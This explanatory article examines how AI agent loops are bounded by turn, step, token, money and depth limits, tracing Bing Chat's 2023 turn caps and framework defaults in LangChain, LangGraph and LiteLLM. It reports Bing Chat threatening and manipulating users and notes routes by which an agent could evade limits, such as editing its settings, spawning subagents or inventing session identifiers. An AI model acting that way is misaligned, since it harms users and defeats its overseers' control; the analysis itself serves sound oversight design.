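# Turn limits, step budgets and recursion caps on AI agent loops

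## What an agent loop is and what a limit on it counts

An AI agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program, called the harness, that lets the model act. The model itself only turns text into text. The harness gives it a task, carries out whatever action the model's reply specifies (running a command, opening a file, searching the web) and sends back the result so that the model can choose the next action. This cycle is the agent loop. One pass through it is a step, the actions are tool calls, and a run is one execution of the whole loop, from receiving the task to stopping.

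The simplest way to restrain such a program is to count something and stop the program when the count reaches a set number. Microsoft did this to its Bing chatbot in 2023 by limiting the length of conversations, and the coding agents of 2026 have limits on steps, spending and the number of other agents they may start. A counter takes a few lines of code and requires no judgement about what the agent is doing. It is less clear how much a counter restrains the agent, because an agent that stops at step 25 and starts again at step 1 with its notes may lose only some time.

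### The loop, step by step

In outline, with a limit of 25 steps, the harness does this:

```
history = [task]
repeat at most 25 times:
    reply = model(history)
    if reply has no tool calls: return reply
    results = carry_out(reply.tool_calls)
    history = history + [reply] + results
stop and report "limit reached"
```

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives a worked example in the documentation for its Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents. A user asks for a fix to the failing tests in auth.ts. In step 1 the model outputs a tool call to run the tests, the harness runs them, and three fail. In step 2 the model calls tools to read the source file and the test file, and the harness returns their contents. In step 3 the model edits the source file and reruns the tests through tool calls, and all three pass. In step 4 the reply contains no tool calls, only a sentence reporting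 the fix, so the fourth line of the outline ends the run. The counter is at 4, so the run ends before reaching the limit of 25.

With a limit of 2, the harness would stop after the model had read the files but before it had changed anything. With a limit of 3, the harness would report an error even though the repair was in place and the tests passed, because the closing message would be a fourth step. Anthropic earlier described the limit as counting only steps with tool calls, in which case 3 would have been enough.

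### Why count at all

The run in the example ended because the model stopped calling tools. Only the counter could otherwise have ended it. According to Anthropic, a loop without limits runs until the model finishes on its own, which suits a narrow task but can take a long time with a request like "improve this codebase". *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that loop without end, does not count an exit that depends on the model's output as a bound. Such an exit may well occur, but nothing forces the model to produce the output that triggers it.

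No general method can tell beforehand whether any given agent will stop. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can take an arbitrary program and its input and always tell correctly whether the program will finish. The proof supposes that such a procedure exists, then builds a program that runs the procedure on its own code, loops forever if the answer is "stops", and stops if the answer is "loops forever". The answer is wrong either way, so no such procedure can exist.

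*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies this to agents. A single call to a language model always ends, because the network does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each token (a word or a piece of one) and the software cuts the reply off after a set number of tokens, even if the model never produces the token that marks the end. An agent loop has no such guarantee, because nothing fixes how many calls the loop makes. A limit on the total number of calls ensures that the loop ends. By the same reasoning, an outer loop that starts a new run whenever the last one hits its limit may never end.

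The theorem should not carry too much weight here. It concerns all possible programs, and plenty of particular ones provably stop. What prevents prediction in practice is more ordinary: the model's next reply depends on test results, web pages and error messages that do not exist until the run is under way. But a counter makes no prediction, so neither problem touches it. Whatever the model writes, the twenty-sixth call does not happen. (Stopping is also all that it guarantees. Melo and colleagues are careful to add that an agent that always halts is not for that reason a well-behaved one, only one whose behaviour people could in principle check.)

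A step limit stops a loop only if each step ends. *Setting Limits*, a guide to the testing software of the UK government's AI Security Institute, warns that a command may hang indefinitely. If one hangs at step 7, the count stays at 7 and never reaches the limit. The guide's example therefore sets a timeout of 3 minutes on each command and a limit of 15 minutes on the whole attempt.

Step limits are older than AI agents. Under the current internet standard, *Internet Protocol, Version 6 (IPv6) Specification* (Deering and Hinden, 2017), every packet carries a hop limit. Each machine that forwards the packet lowers the limit by one, and a machine discards the packet when the limit reaches zero. Ethereum, a blockchain that runs its users' programs, also needs a limit because no general method can tell whether a program will ever stop (the halting problem). It therefore requires each transaction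 to include a maximum number of computational steps, called its gas limit. If a transaction exceeds that limit, Ethereum reverses its effects, but the sender still pays the fee.

### What the number counts

A harness can count almost anything it handles, and each unit leaves something out.

| Unit | What adds to the count | What the count leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Chat turns | A user message and the reply to it | All the steps between the two |
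| Steps | One pass through the loop, with one call to the model | Several tool calls in the same pass |
| Tool calls | One action by the harness | How much a single action does |
| Tokens | Text that the model reads or writes | Effects outside the text |
| Money | Tokens multiplied by their price | The extra steps that a price cut buys |
| Clock time | Seconds since the start | Agents working side by side |
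| Depth | A layer of agents started by the layer above | The number of agents in each layer |
| Agents at once | An agent now running | Agents that have finished and made room for others |

The word "turn" causes most of the confusion because it can mean either one exchange with a user or one pass through the agent's loop. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an account of OpenAI's coding agent, uses the first sense and notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in one turn. Anthropic uses the second sense in the Agent SDK, but the first in *Task budgets*, a guide for developers who call the same models directly, where a turn is everything the model does in response to one user message. OpenAI's *Running agents* uses both senses on one page. It describes a whole run as one turn of a conversation, but the max_turns setting limits the passes through the loop within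 that run. A limit of ten turns may therefore mean ten exchanges with a person or ten calls to a model, which could take less than a minute.

The counts can differ widely within a single run. In *Budgets*, Avilla (2026) sent an Anthropic agent one message, asking for a report on the companies that sell software-monitoring tools. To produce it, the agent made more than a hundred tool calls, mostly web searches and page fetches, at a cost of $1.83, all within one chat turn. By the time the agent had sent ten web searches, the model had written only 606 tokens. A step limit doesn't cap the number of tool calls either, so TanStack's *maxIterations*, the reference page for a step limit in a programming library, points developers to a separate check for that.

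Token counts need the most care, because a harness normally resends the whole history with every call. Anthropic gives the example of a code security check that takes three calls. The model writes 5,000 tokens, receives a tool result of 2,800, writes 4,000 more, receives another result of 1,200 and writes a final report of 6,000. The total is 15,000 tokens if only the model's writing counts, and 19,000 if each piece of text counts once. It rises to about 35,800 if all input and output on each call counts, including resent history, which is the default in the UK AISI software. The same work can therefore count more than twice as much against a token budget, meaning a limit on the tokens of a run, depending on the counting method. The gap widens as a run goes on. Bolin acknowledges that the total amount of data sent grows with the square of the conversation's length.

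This growth would once have limited how long an agent could run, because every model has a context window, the most text it can take into account at once, and a long enough history fills it. Codex now uses compaction, in which the harness replaces the history with a shorter version once it passes a threshold, and the agent carries on. This in effect removes a limit that nobody had chosen, so developers now have to set one deliberately.

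For time limits, UK AISI separates clock time from working time, which leaves out time an agent spends waiting for a busy server or a person's approval. An agent can run much longer than its working limit, so the developers advise setting a clock limit as well.

### What happens at the limit

The simplest outcome of reaching a limit is an error. OpenAI's toolkit raises one when a run exceeds its step limit, and the program that started the run has to handle it. Anthropic's toolkit returns an error result with a session identifier, which a developer can use to resume the session with its earlier context restored.

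A harness can instead force a final answer by calling the model one last time without tools, or by supplying its own text. OpenAI's example of the second method is a stock apology that asks the user to narrow the request. In testing, a partial result is more common. The UK AISI software scores whatever the agent has produced when it reaches the limit, nearly always as incorrect.

The last possibility is that the harness pauses the agent and asks whether to continue. Avilla had given the agent a cap of 10 cents. The session paused after 11 tool calls, before the agent had written any of the report, and kept its files and conversation. When Avilla raised the cap to $5.00, the agent resumed without a further message and finished the report. In this case the cap only delayed the task. Unlike Ethereum's limit, an agent limit doesn't undo earlier steps, so when a harness stops an agent halfway,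 its changes to files remain and any emails it sent have already gone out.

Avilla's cap is an enforced limit, which means that code applies it and the agent cannot change it. Spending can still go slightly over, because the platform checks it only between calls to the model and lets the call that crosses the limit finish, which is why the session paused at 12 cents. An advisory limit, such as Anthropic's task budgets, is a number that the harness gives the model but does not enforce. The model sees a running countdown of tokens and uses it to wrap up in time, but it may go over, and Anthropic describes the budget as "a soft hint, not a hard cap". The company recommends setting an enforced maximum as well, but that maximum applies to each call rather than to the loop, so even the two together do not limit the number of calls. Once the agent has stopped, a user message containing only the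 word "Continue." starts a fresh budget.

### Bound or interruption

A limit restricts an agent's agency if it prevents the agent from pursuing goals it could otherwise pursue. If the agent still reaches the same goals after an interruption, the limit is only an inconvenience.

A step limit alone does little to determine whether a task can be completed. Suppose a task takes 200 steps and the limit is 25 per run. If every run starts from nothing, no number of runs will complete the task. If each run picks up where the last one stopped, eight runs will complete it. If the task divides neatly, eight agents working in parallel might complete it in the time of one run, with each staying within the limit.

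Real cases will often fall somewhere between. Interruptions take time and money, which may be enough to stop an agent from reaching a goal that has a deadline or that nobody will pay for twice. If a person has to approve each new run, they can also refuse. Their decision is then the bound, and the counter determines when they make it.

Four questions help to tell a bound from an interruption.

1. Does the limit cover every path by which the loop can repeat? A limit that does is an effective bound. Hou and colleagues point out that developers sometimes place a limit outside the path that actually repeats. A limit can also cover one path and miss another. In Anthropic's toolkit, a user message that is still waiting when the step limit falls starts a new count of steps, while the spending total carries on from where it was.

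2. Can the agent change the limit? In Avilla's demonstration the developer's program raised the cap from outside the session. An agent that can edit its own settings file, or start a new copy of itself from the command line, is in a different position.

3. Does work carry over to the next run? It may do so through a saved conversation, through files or through notes that the agent wrote for itself. The count need not carry over with it. Docker, whose software runs agents on a server, keeps the spending counters in memory only, so a restart sets them back to zero even when the agent resumes a stored conversation.

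4. Can the work be spread over more agents? A subagent is an agent that another agent starts, with its own loop and its own working text. If each has its own allowance of 25 steps, a main agent with ten subagents has 275 steps to use. A shared allowance closes this route: both Anthropic's spending cap and Docker's budgets include what subagents spend, though Docker gives unrelated sessions separate allowances. A depth limit, which restricts the layers of subagents below the main agent, does not close it. With two layers and five subagents to each agent, 30 subagents can still work on the task.

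## Bing Chat in 2023: limiting the length of a conversation

Ten days after launching its Bing chatbot, Microsoft limited the number of chat turns (exchanges with a user) in a conversation, because long conversations had produced hostile and amorous replies. It began raising the limit within days. Bing Chat could search the web and write text but could take no other action, so it was barely an agent by the standards of 2026. It is still a well-documented case of a company limiting turns in response to a model's bad behaviour.

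### Ten days in February

Microsoft launched the new Bing as a preview on 7 February 2023 (Microsoft (2023)). People gained access through a waiting list, and within a week some were posting conversations that had gone badly wrong. The programmer Simon Willison collected screenshots of several in a blog post (Willison (2023), in *Bing*). Such screenshots are easy to fake, but Willison judged these genuine, mainly because they were so similar.

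In one conversation, a user asked where the new *Avatar* film was showing. The chatbot replied that the film, which had opened in December 2022, was not out yet. It gave the day's date as 12 February 2023 and then insisted that the year was 2022. As the user kept correcting it, the chatbot went from apologizing to accusing the user, and finally told the user to admit the mistake, change the subject or come back "with a better attitude". When another user pointed out that it could not remember earlier conversations, the chatbot replied with long strings of sentences about sadness and fear. Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich who had got the chatbot to print its hidden instructions, asked for its honest opinion of him. It called him a potential threat, said its rules mattered more than not harming him and warned that it might report him to the authorities.

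The best-known conversation was a two-hour exchange with Kevin Roose, a technology columnist. Roose reported in The New York Times that the chatbot, using its internal code name Sydney, wrote about hacking computers and spreading misinformation, then told him that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Mind Matters' *Love at First Click* (2023) reprinted a passage from the column in which Roose said the chatbot stayed on this subject for much of an hour, despite his efforts to change it.

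By then, Microsoft had reviewed its first week of testing in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*. It wrote that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies outside "our designed tone". Microsoft explained that a very long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes took on the tone in which people addressed it. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, similarly told reporters when discussing Roose's conversation that the more a user teased the model down a hallucinatory path, "the further and further it gets away from grounded reality". According to Mollman (2023), who reported the remark for Fortune, Scott added that Microsoft might experiment with limiting the length of conversations.

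On 17 February 2023, Microsoft limited Bing Chat to 5 turns per session and 50 per day, as described in *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*. After the fifth turn, Bing Chat displayed a prompt to start a new topic, and the user could clear the context by clicking a broom icon. The limit was enforced, and only Microsoft could raise it, but users could start a new session immediately, up to ten full sessions a day.

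Microsoft supported the number with usage data, writing that the vast majority of users found their answers within 5 turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. These figures use different units, and 50 messages would be 25 turns if Microsoft counted both sides of the conversation. The company gave no figure for conversations of 6 to 14 turns, which the limit cut short even though Microsoft had reported the problems in conversations of 15 or more questions.

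### Which incidents needed many turns

The *Avatar* quarrel ran to at least twelve user messages, and perhaps more, since Willison's post printed only highlights. The chatbot got the film's release wrong in its opening replies, and the argument about the year began soon afterwards. At about the eighth message it complained that the user was wasting its time, and two messages later it said the user had "not been a good user". A limit of 5 would not have prevented the wrong answer, but it would have ended the conversation before the abuse.

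The conversation about memory is a harder case for Microsoft because it fits within the limit the company chose. The screenshots contain five user messages. Expressions of sadness begin in the third reply, and the fifth includes the question "Why do I have to be Bing Search?" Von Hagen received his threat after only one message. Factual errors also occurred with almost no conversation. In Microsoft's own launch demonstration, a summary of company accounts gave one retailer's earnings per share as $1.65 instead of $2.00.

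Von Hagen's case also shows that, even after a session's context is cleared, a chatbot with web search can find what people have published about that session. Before replying, the chatbot searched the web for his name and for "Bing Chat", and its reply referred to his recent tweets about its hidden instructions.

Roose's conversation is the one that a short limit would most plausibly have prevented. The attempt to break up his marriage existed only in the text of the conversation, so deleting that text would have left the program nothing to continue from. The deletion would have mattered more than the turn limit itself. If Microsoft had stopped the chat every five turns but kept the history, Roose would only have had to click a button to continue, and the declarations could have gone on.

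### Why long conversations go wrong

A chatbot of this kind had no memory of a conversation apart from its text. Microsoft explained in *The new Bing* (2023) that, for each reply, the program sent the model the user's message, the recent conversation history, the company's instructions and the top search results. The history included the model's own earlier replies, and a language model tends to continue a text consistently with what came before. Once the chatbot had written that *Avatar* was unreleased, it could stay consistent only by claiming that the year was 2022, and each defence of that claim added to the text that the next reply had to fit. Tone can build up in the same way. After eight quarrelsome exchanges, the ninth is likely to be quarrelsome too, while the company's instructions stay the same length and make up a shrinking share of the input.

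Later research has measured both of the effects Microsoft described. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) studied the confusion in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They took tasks a model could do from a single message, such as a programming exercise or a maths problem, and split each instruction into pieces. A second model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models, six kinds of task and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, performance was on average 39% lower than when the model received the whole instruction at the start. The models did almost as well with all the pieces listed in one message as with the original wording, so splitting the instruction does not in itself explain the drop.

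The researchers also distinguished a model's best performance from its reliability. Scores in the best runs fell by only about 15%, but the gap between the best and worst runs on the same task more than doubled. Models tended to guess details the user had not yet supplied, produce a full answer too early and then build on it after later messages had contradicted it.

The loss already appears in conversations of two turns, so no usable turn limit is low enough to prevent it. It helped to gather everything said so far into one message and start a new conversation with it. Microsoft's broom icon did roughly the same, but without carrying over what had been said. The simulated user in the experiment hands out facts one at a time, which makes it less helpful than most people, and the models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so the size of the drop may be quite different now.

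*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers working with Anthropic, describes a closer match for the drift in tone. The researchers had three openly available models play 275 characters and recorded the models' internal activity, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. The characters differed mainly in how closely they resembled the helpful assistant that companies train their models to be. The researchers then simulated long conversations and tracked where each reply fell on this scale. The models stayed near the assistant end in conversations about coding, but moved away from it in conversations that resembled therapy or pressed the model about its own nature. Harmful replies became more likely as the models moved away from the assistant end. When the researchers held the internal activity within its normal range, harmful replies to prompts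 designed to draw the model out of its role fell by about half, with little or no loss of ability.

Roose's conversation was long, but he had also asked the chatbot to describe its "shadow self". On this evidence, the subject may well have affected the chatbot's responses more than the length did. A turn limit applies regardless of subject, so if Microsoft sets it low enough to protect a user talking about loneliness, it also cuts off a user discussing a programming error.

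### From 5 turns to 30

Microsoft raised the limit for the first time within five days, and went on raising it until June.

| Date in 2023 | Turns per conversation | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 |
| By 4 March | 8 | 100 |
| By 7 March | 8 | 120 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
| Mid-March | 15 | 150 |
| By 31 March | 20 | 200 |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 |

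Managers announced most of the increases on Twitter, and trade sites reported them. Neowin's *Bing Chat now has eight turns for each session* (2023) covers the increase to 8 turns, Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day* covers the increase to 15, and Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit* (2023) covers the increase to 20.

Demand drove the first increase. The limit had caused a backlash on social media, as Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* noted, and Microsoft acknowledged in *The new Bing and Edge – Increasing Limits on Chat Sessions* that many users wanted longer chats back. Microsoft reported no improvement in the model at that point. It played down the problem, attributing the limit to "a handful of cases" and adding that internal testing would not typically turn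 up such long sessions. But the chatbot had already rattled users months before the February launch, as Mollman (2023) reported in *'You are irrelevant and doomed'*, which weakens that defence.

There is some evidence that Bing Chat's behaviour had improved when Microsoft raised the limit in March, but all of it comes from Microsoft. The company's release notes from early that month listed changes to behaviour that had made replies seem "defensive or adversarial". Neowin's *Bing Chat increases individual chat turns sessions from 8 to 10* (2023) quotes Yusuf Mehdi, a vice president, who announced the rise to 10 turns and credited the engineers with "steady progress with quality of experience". A day earlier, Mikhail Parakhin, who ran the company's advertising and web services, wrote that the limit of 8 "seems to be holding up fine", according to Neowin's *Bing Chat now has 120 daily turns*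 (2023). Microsoft evidently raised the limit by small amounts and watched the results before raising it again.

By mid-March the limit had reached 15 questions, the length at which Microsoft had reported problems, and by the end of the month it was higher. Microsoft never published the rate of bad replies for conversations of any length, so outsiders cannot tell whether 20-turn conversations went wrong less often in April than in February or Microsoft had become more willing to tolerate the failures. The company named GPT-4 as the underlying model in both April 2023 and February 2024, so any improvement probably came from adjustments to the model and the software around it rather than from a new model. The most likely explanation is that users' complaints determined how quickly Microsoft raised the limit, and engineering work kept the longer conversations acceptable, but the only evidence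 for the effect of the engineering work is Microsoft's word.

In the first weeks, the limits inconvenienced users more than the usage data suggested. The chatbot lost the whole conversation after the fifth turn, so anyone still working on a question had to explain it again. Ordinary searches also counted toward the daily total until Microsoft promised to exclude them. Users had no warning that they were close to the turn limit until the company added a counter, which it did only after raising the limit to 6. It conceded that people found it hard to predict when they would have to start again.

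When Microsoft raised the limit to 30, it told users in its *Bing Preview Release Notes* that they could return to chats that had reached the old limit and continue where they had left off. The February limit had originally ended conversations for good, but users could now resume these chats some weeks later.

By September, Parakhin was instead describing the limit as mostly a way to slow down automated programs and a reminder to start a new conversation when the topic changed. "Nobody hits 30, like, seriously," he wrote in a post that Search Engine Roundtable reproduced. But Microsoft (2024) still gave the original reason in its February 2024 account of safeguards, saying that very long sessions could make replies repetitive, unhelpful or wrong in tone.

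### What Copilot limits now

Microsoft renamed the chatbot Copilot in Bing in November 2023, and Copilot later became a separate product. In spring 2024, Microsoft removed the limits on chats and turns from the business version and, in the same announcement, gave it priority access to a newer model with a context window of 128,000 tokens, or about 300 pages (Neowin, *Copilot for Microsoft 365 adds GPT-4 Turbo model*). The consumer version seems to have lost its limit that autumn too. In October 2024, a user wrote on Microsoft's support forum that a recent update had removed the limit on messages per conversation (Chobitsu (2024), in *Copilot*). The user had then continued one conversation for some 10,000 messages, until Copilot answered every new message with an error.

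As of November 2026, the consumer version of Copilot has no published limit on the length of a conversation, and Microsoft (2026) does not list one among Copilot's safeguards. Copilot instead has an advisory limit, a notification that may suggest the user take a break after a long stretch of continuous conversation. A writer for Windows Latest (2026) received it after several hours of intermittent research. The notification included the words "Copilot is an AI, but you're not" and a button to dismiss it. Five minutes later, the writer was using the chat as before.

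The business version still ends long chats, but the limit is not public. According to a reply in *Sorry, this conversation has reached its limit. Let's start a new chat*, a thread on Microsoft's community forum, users have observed that chats usually end after 80 to 120 messages, or 25,000 to 40,000 tokens. Administrators cannot change the limit. The reply suggests asking Copilot for a summary and pasting it into a new chat to continue the work, but another user objected in February 2026 that Copilot gives no warning in time to do so.

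Most of Copilot's other limits now concern how much people use it and what they pay. Free users can chat "subject to available capacity and limits", according to Microsoft's notice on the updated app, and those who reach a limit can pay or come back later. In November 2026 Microsoft began applying "fair use" limits to business users without a paid Copilot licence. The thresholds are unpublished and can vary during the day, as Millward (2026) reported in *Microsoft Starts Limiting Copilot Chat Usage For Users Without Paid Licenses*. Limits that a subscription can lift protect computing capacity and revenue, but they don't address whether replies get worse as a conversation gets longer.

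### Limits for the user's sake

In 2023, long conversations with Bing Chat mostly embarrassed Microsoft. By 2025, the worry had shifted to people who talked to chatbots for hours a day, some of them children and some in distress. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable as a conversation grows. The company wrote that ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. The same day, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT sued OpenAI.

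OpenAI responded by promising to make the safeguards work in long conversations, rather than by limiting turns. Earlier that month, it had introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. This choice is defensible because a hard stop could cut off a person in crisis mid-conversation, and that person could immediately start a new one. But a reminder only helps someone who is willing to act on it, and the people most absorbed in a conversation are presumably the least willing.

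Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, went much further with minors. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then it would limit them to two hours a day and gradually reduce that allowance. The company counts time per user, not per conversation, so starting a new chat doesn't give a teenager more time. The ban can work only as well as the company's methods of estimating age, because a 15-year-old it takes for an adult has no limit.

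Lawmakers in California and New York have chosen to require reminders in long chatbot conversations rather than limit their length. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to companion chatbots, meaning systems that simulate a continuing social relationship. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must by default show a notice at least every three hours of continuing conversation. The notice must suggest a break and state that the chatbot is not human. An operator that shows the notice on time has met this duty, even if the child dismisses it and keeps talking. Users can sue an operator that breaks the law and recover at least $1,000 per violation. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, sets the same three-hour interval and covers adults as well, but its notice need only state that the user is not talking to a person.

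## From Auto-GPT to LangGraph: step limits in agent frameworks

While Microsoft was still raising the turn limit on Bing Chat, programmers had begun to run similar models in loops that needed no user message between replies. Auto-GPT, a free program from the spring of 2023, was among the first. The user typed in a goal, and the program called OpenAI's GPT-4 repeatedly, searching the web and storing files along the way. Its project page, which included a demonstration dated 16 April 2023, described it as one of the first examples of GPT-4 "running fully autonomously".

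By default, Auto-GPT asked the user to authorize each action. This was in effect a limit of one step, after which the user decided whether to continue. Users could remove these requests by switching on continuous mode. *Usage*, an early Auto-GPT guide, marked this mode with a skull, advised against it and warned that the AI might "run forever or carry out actions you would not usually authorize". Users could stop it by pressing Ctrl+C.

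A step limit prevents an agent from running forever, but it doesn't prevent an unwanted early action, such as deleting the wrong folder at step 1. AutoGPT (formerly spelled Auto-GPT) has a continuous mode that runs without user approval, and it has no step limit unless the user sets one. The program also saves the agent's state when it stops, so the user can resume it later.

### A fixed message or a last answer

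Developers who do not want to write their own agent loop can use a framework, a code library that already contains one. LangChain, a framework from the same period, has a max_iterations setting that limits the number of steps.

LangChain's *Cap the max number of iterations* demonstrates an iteration limit on a GPT-3.5 agent whose only tool is a calculator. To keep the agent busy, the prompt instructs it to call a nonexistent tool named Jester three times and to disbelieve any message that the tool is invalid. Without the limit, the agent ran for about seven seconds, reported that it had called Jester three times and gave "Jester" as its answer. With a limit of 2, it stopped after about three seconds and returned "Agent stopped due to max iterations."

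LangChain offers the limit as protection against agents that "go haywire". Its demonstration shows how the setting works, but not that this agent needed it, since the agent also stopped by itself without a limit. The fixed message appears in the same place as an ordinary answer, so a program that does not check for it could pass it to a customer as the result.

LangChain's older reference also lists a setting called early_stopping_method, which determined whether an agent that reached its limit returned the fixed message or one last answer from the model. A last answer saves some of the work, but it can look finished even if the agent ran out of steps halfway. The fixed message discards the work, but readers won't mistake it for an answer.

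### Counting steps in a graph

LangChain later published a guide to moving these older agents to LangGraph, its second framework. In LangGraph, a developer describes an agent as a graph. The nodes are functions, which may call a model or run any other code, and the edges determine which node runs next. A simple agent needs only a node that calls the model and a node that carries out its tool calls, with an edge from the tool node back to the model node.

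LangGraph's limit on such a loop is misleadingly named recursion_limit. In programming, recursion means that a function calls itself, and a recursion limit normally caps how deeply those calls can be nested. LangGraph's limit instead caps the number of super-steps in one run, according to LangChain's *Graph API overview*. A super-step is a round in which every node that is ready runs at the same time, so nodes that run in parallel share a super-step, while nodes that run in sequence use separate ones. When a run exceeds the limit, LangGraph raises an error that, according to LangChain's *GraphRecursionError*, is a type of Python's own recursion error, even if nothing in the graph has called itself.

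A graph might cycle through four nodes: a planner, a web search, a search of a company's files and a draft writer. Each round uses 4 steps, so under a limit of 25 the graph completes six rounds in 24 steps. The planner then runs once more as step 25, and LangGraph raises the error. In a smaller example from LangChain, two alternating nodes run twice each under a limit of 4 before the error.

If the developer runs the two searches in parallel, a round takes 3 steps instead of 4, and the same limit allows eight full rounds. The nodes then run 33 times in total instead of 25, although each node does the same work as before.

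Parallel tool calls widen the gap between the number of steps and the number of actions. In *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, a developer, nirgi, reported a run that made 17 model calls and 60 tool calls without reaching its limit of 50. Another user, pawel-twardziak, explained from the source code that all the tool calls in one reply run within a single step. The 17 model calls and some 16 rounds of tool calls therefore took only about 33 to 35 steps. The agent averaged nearly four tool calls per round, but the number of calls in a round doesn't affect the step count.

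The gap can be even larger. LangGraph can start one copy of a node for each item in a list whose length is only known during the run. The copies run in parallel, so 500 of them count as one step. A node can also contain any code, so one with its own loop could call a model a thousand times in a single step, and a limit that doesn't count the inner loop's iterations is not an effective bound.

Middleware can also use up steps. LangChain lets developers add this extra code at fixed points in the loop, for instance to shorten the history or remove personal data, and some of it runs as separate nodes that count toward the limit. By pawel-twardziak's formula, a limit of 50 allows 25 model calls without middleware, but only 12 if one piece of middleware, such as logging code, runs before every model call and another runs after it.

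The formula is one user's reading of the code. It was prompted by nirgi's agent, for which it gives at most 16 model calls, based on pawel-twardziak's understanding of the set-up, but the logged run made 17. The thread's advice, which does not depend on the exact figure, is to limit model calls and tool calls directly, for example at 15 and 60, and to leave the recursion limit at 200 to catch bugs.

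### The defaults

The default limit applies to every developer who never chooses a number. Defaults run from none at all to 9,999, though the units differ.

| Software | What it counts | Default limit | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT classic, continuous mode | Steps without approval | None | The run ends, and the user can resume the saved agent |
| LangGraph for JavaScript | Super-steps | 25 | An error |
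| LangGraph for Python | Super-steps | 25 in LangChain's reference, perhaps higher in recent versions | An error |
| LangChain's create_agent for Python | Super-steps | 9,999 | An error |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Calls to the model | 10 in a 2025 version | An error, or a reply that the developer has written in advance |

The figure for OpenAI's toolkit comes from Tessl, a third party that publishes a copy of the toolkit's reference. The toolkit's turn limit still applies after a handoff, in which one agent passes the conversation to another. According to OpenAI's description, a handoff changes the agent but continues the same loop, so the second agent gets only the turns the first left unused.

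LangChain's help page on the recursion error, *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT*, advises developers with complex graphs to pass in a higher limit and gives a line of code that does so. The limit in that example was 100 in 2025 and had risen to 1,000 by 2026.

The default limit for create_agent, LangChain's ready-made agent loop, rose much further. In October 2025, UK59 reported in *How to set recursion_limit for create_agent (v1)?* still getting the error at 25 steps. LangChain listed an update to create_agent's limit in the changes for a late March 2026 release, and by November it gave the limit as 9,999. By the forum formula, an agent without middleware can now make 4,999 model calls before the error, up from 12. The line of code meant to raise the limit to 1,000 would lower it for create_agent agents.

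LangGraph's own default limit is still 25 in the JavaScript version, but it may well have risen in the Python version too. LangChain's *recursion_limit* gives the Python default as 25, as does a line of LangGraph's source code that a user quoted in *Best practices for parallel nodes (fanouts)*. But krishnaik.in's *When a loop will not stop*, a tutorial for version 1.2, describes the default as high enough that a sensible program never reaches it. The tutorial gives no figure, though 25 hardly fits that description, since LangChain itself acknowledges that complex graphs may reach the default in normal use.

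The tutorial also differs from LangChain on what to do after the error. It treats the error as a sign that the loop cannot make progress, so a bigger number "only delays the same ending". LangChain recognizes that a healthy graph may also hit the limit because it needs more steps. Which cause is more likely depends on the limit. An agent that has made 12 model calls may be in the middle of ordinary work, while one that has made almost 5,000 is much more likely to be stuck. A limit of 9,999 can catch bugs but hardly works as a budget, and LangChain advises developers to set a lower limit, or to cap model calls, for agents that serve real users.

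### Raising the limit and resuming

In these frameworks, the developer sets the limit in the program that starts the agent, and the model cannot change it unless its tools let it edit that program. But other software can override the developer's setting. *Increasing recursion limit on deployment*, by rkauf, describes a developer who set a limit of 100, which worked on the developer's own machine. On LangChain's hosting service, the same program still stopped at 25. Setting a different default in the server's configuration did not help, because the service discarded that value unless each request included its own limit.

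This fault was easy to notice because runs stopped early. If a hosting service replaced a limit of 25 with one of 9,999, no error would appear, and the developer might find out only from the bill. Developers who rely on a limit should therefore test it where the agent will run, with a task that must exceed it.

How much work an agent loses at the limit depends on what the program has saved. In *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer complained that they could retrieve neither the final output nor the last tool result after the error, though the agent had evidently done some of the work. Trying one more step produced the same error.

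LangGraph also returns no partial result with its error, but a developer can add a checkpointer, which saves the graph's state after every super-step. The program can then read the saved state and continue the same thread with a new limit. In pawel-twardziak's example, the first attempt has a limit of 50 and the second a limit of 200. The resumed agent loses no work because LangGraph raises the error between steps, after saving the last one. With a checkpointer, pawel-twardziak wrote, the error is "a pause", and a short piece of code can resume the agent without anyone's approval.

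### A counter outside the framework

A developer can also put the counter outside the framework. LiteLLM is a gateway, a program that forwards an agent's requests to the companies that run the models. LiteLLM's *Agent Iteration Budgets* explains that an administrator can cap both the number of model calls in a session and the money spent on them. Its example sets the caps at 25 calls and $5.00. Once a session goes over either cap, the gateway refuses further requests with error 429, the standard web code for too many requests.

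If all of an agent's model calls pass through the gateway, this counter includes calls that recursion_limit misses, such as those from a loop inside a single node. Caps set through LiteLLM's API also apply to all of the agent's access keys together, so adding a key does not raise the limit. But the iteration cap counts only model calls, so a model reply that leads to forty tool calls still adds only one to the count.

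The gateway counts calls by grouping them under a session identifier that the calling program attaches to each request. LiteLLM can be set to reject any request from the agent that lacks an identifier, but a program that made up a new one for every request would pass this check and start a new count each time. This could happen through a programming mistake, or on purpose if the agent can write and run code that sends its own requests.

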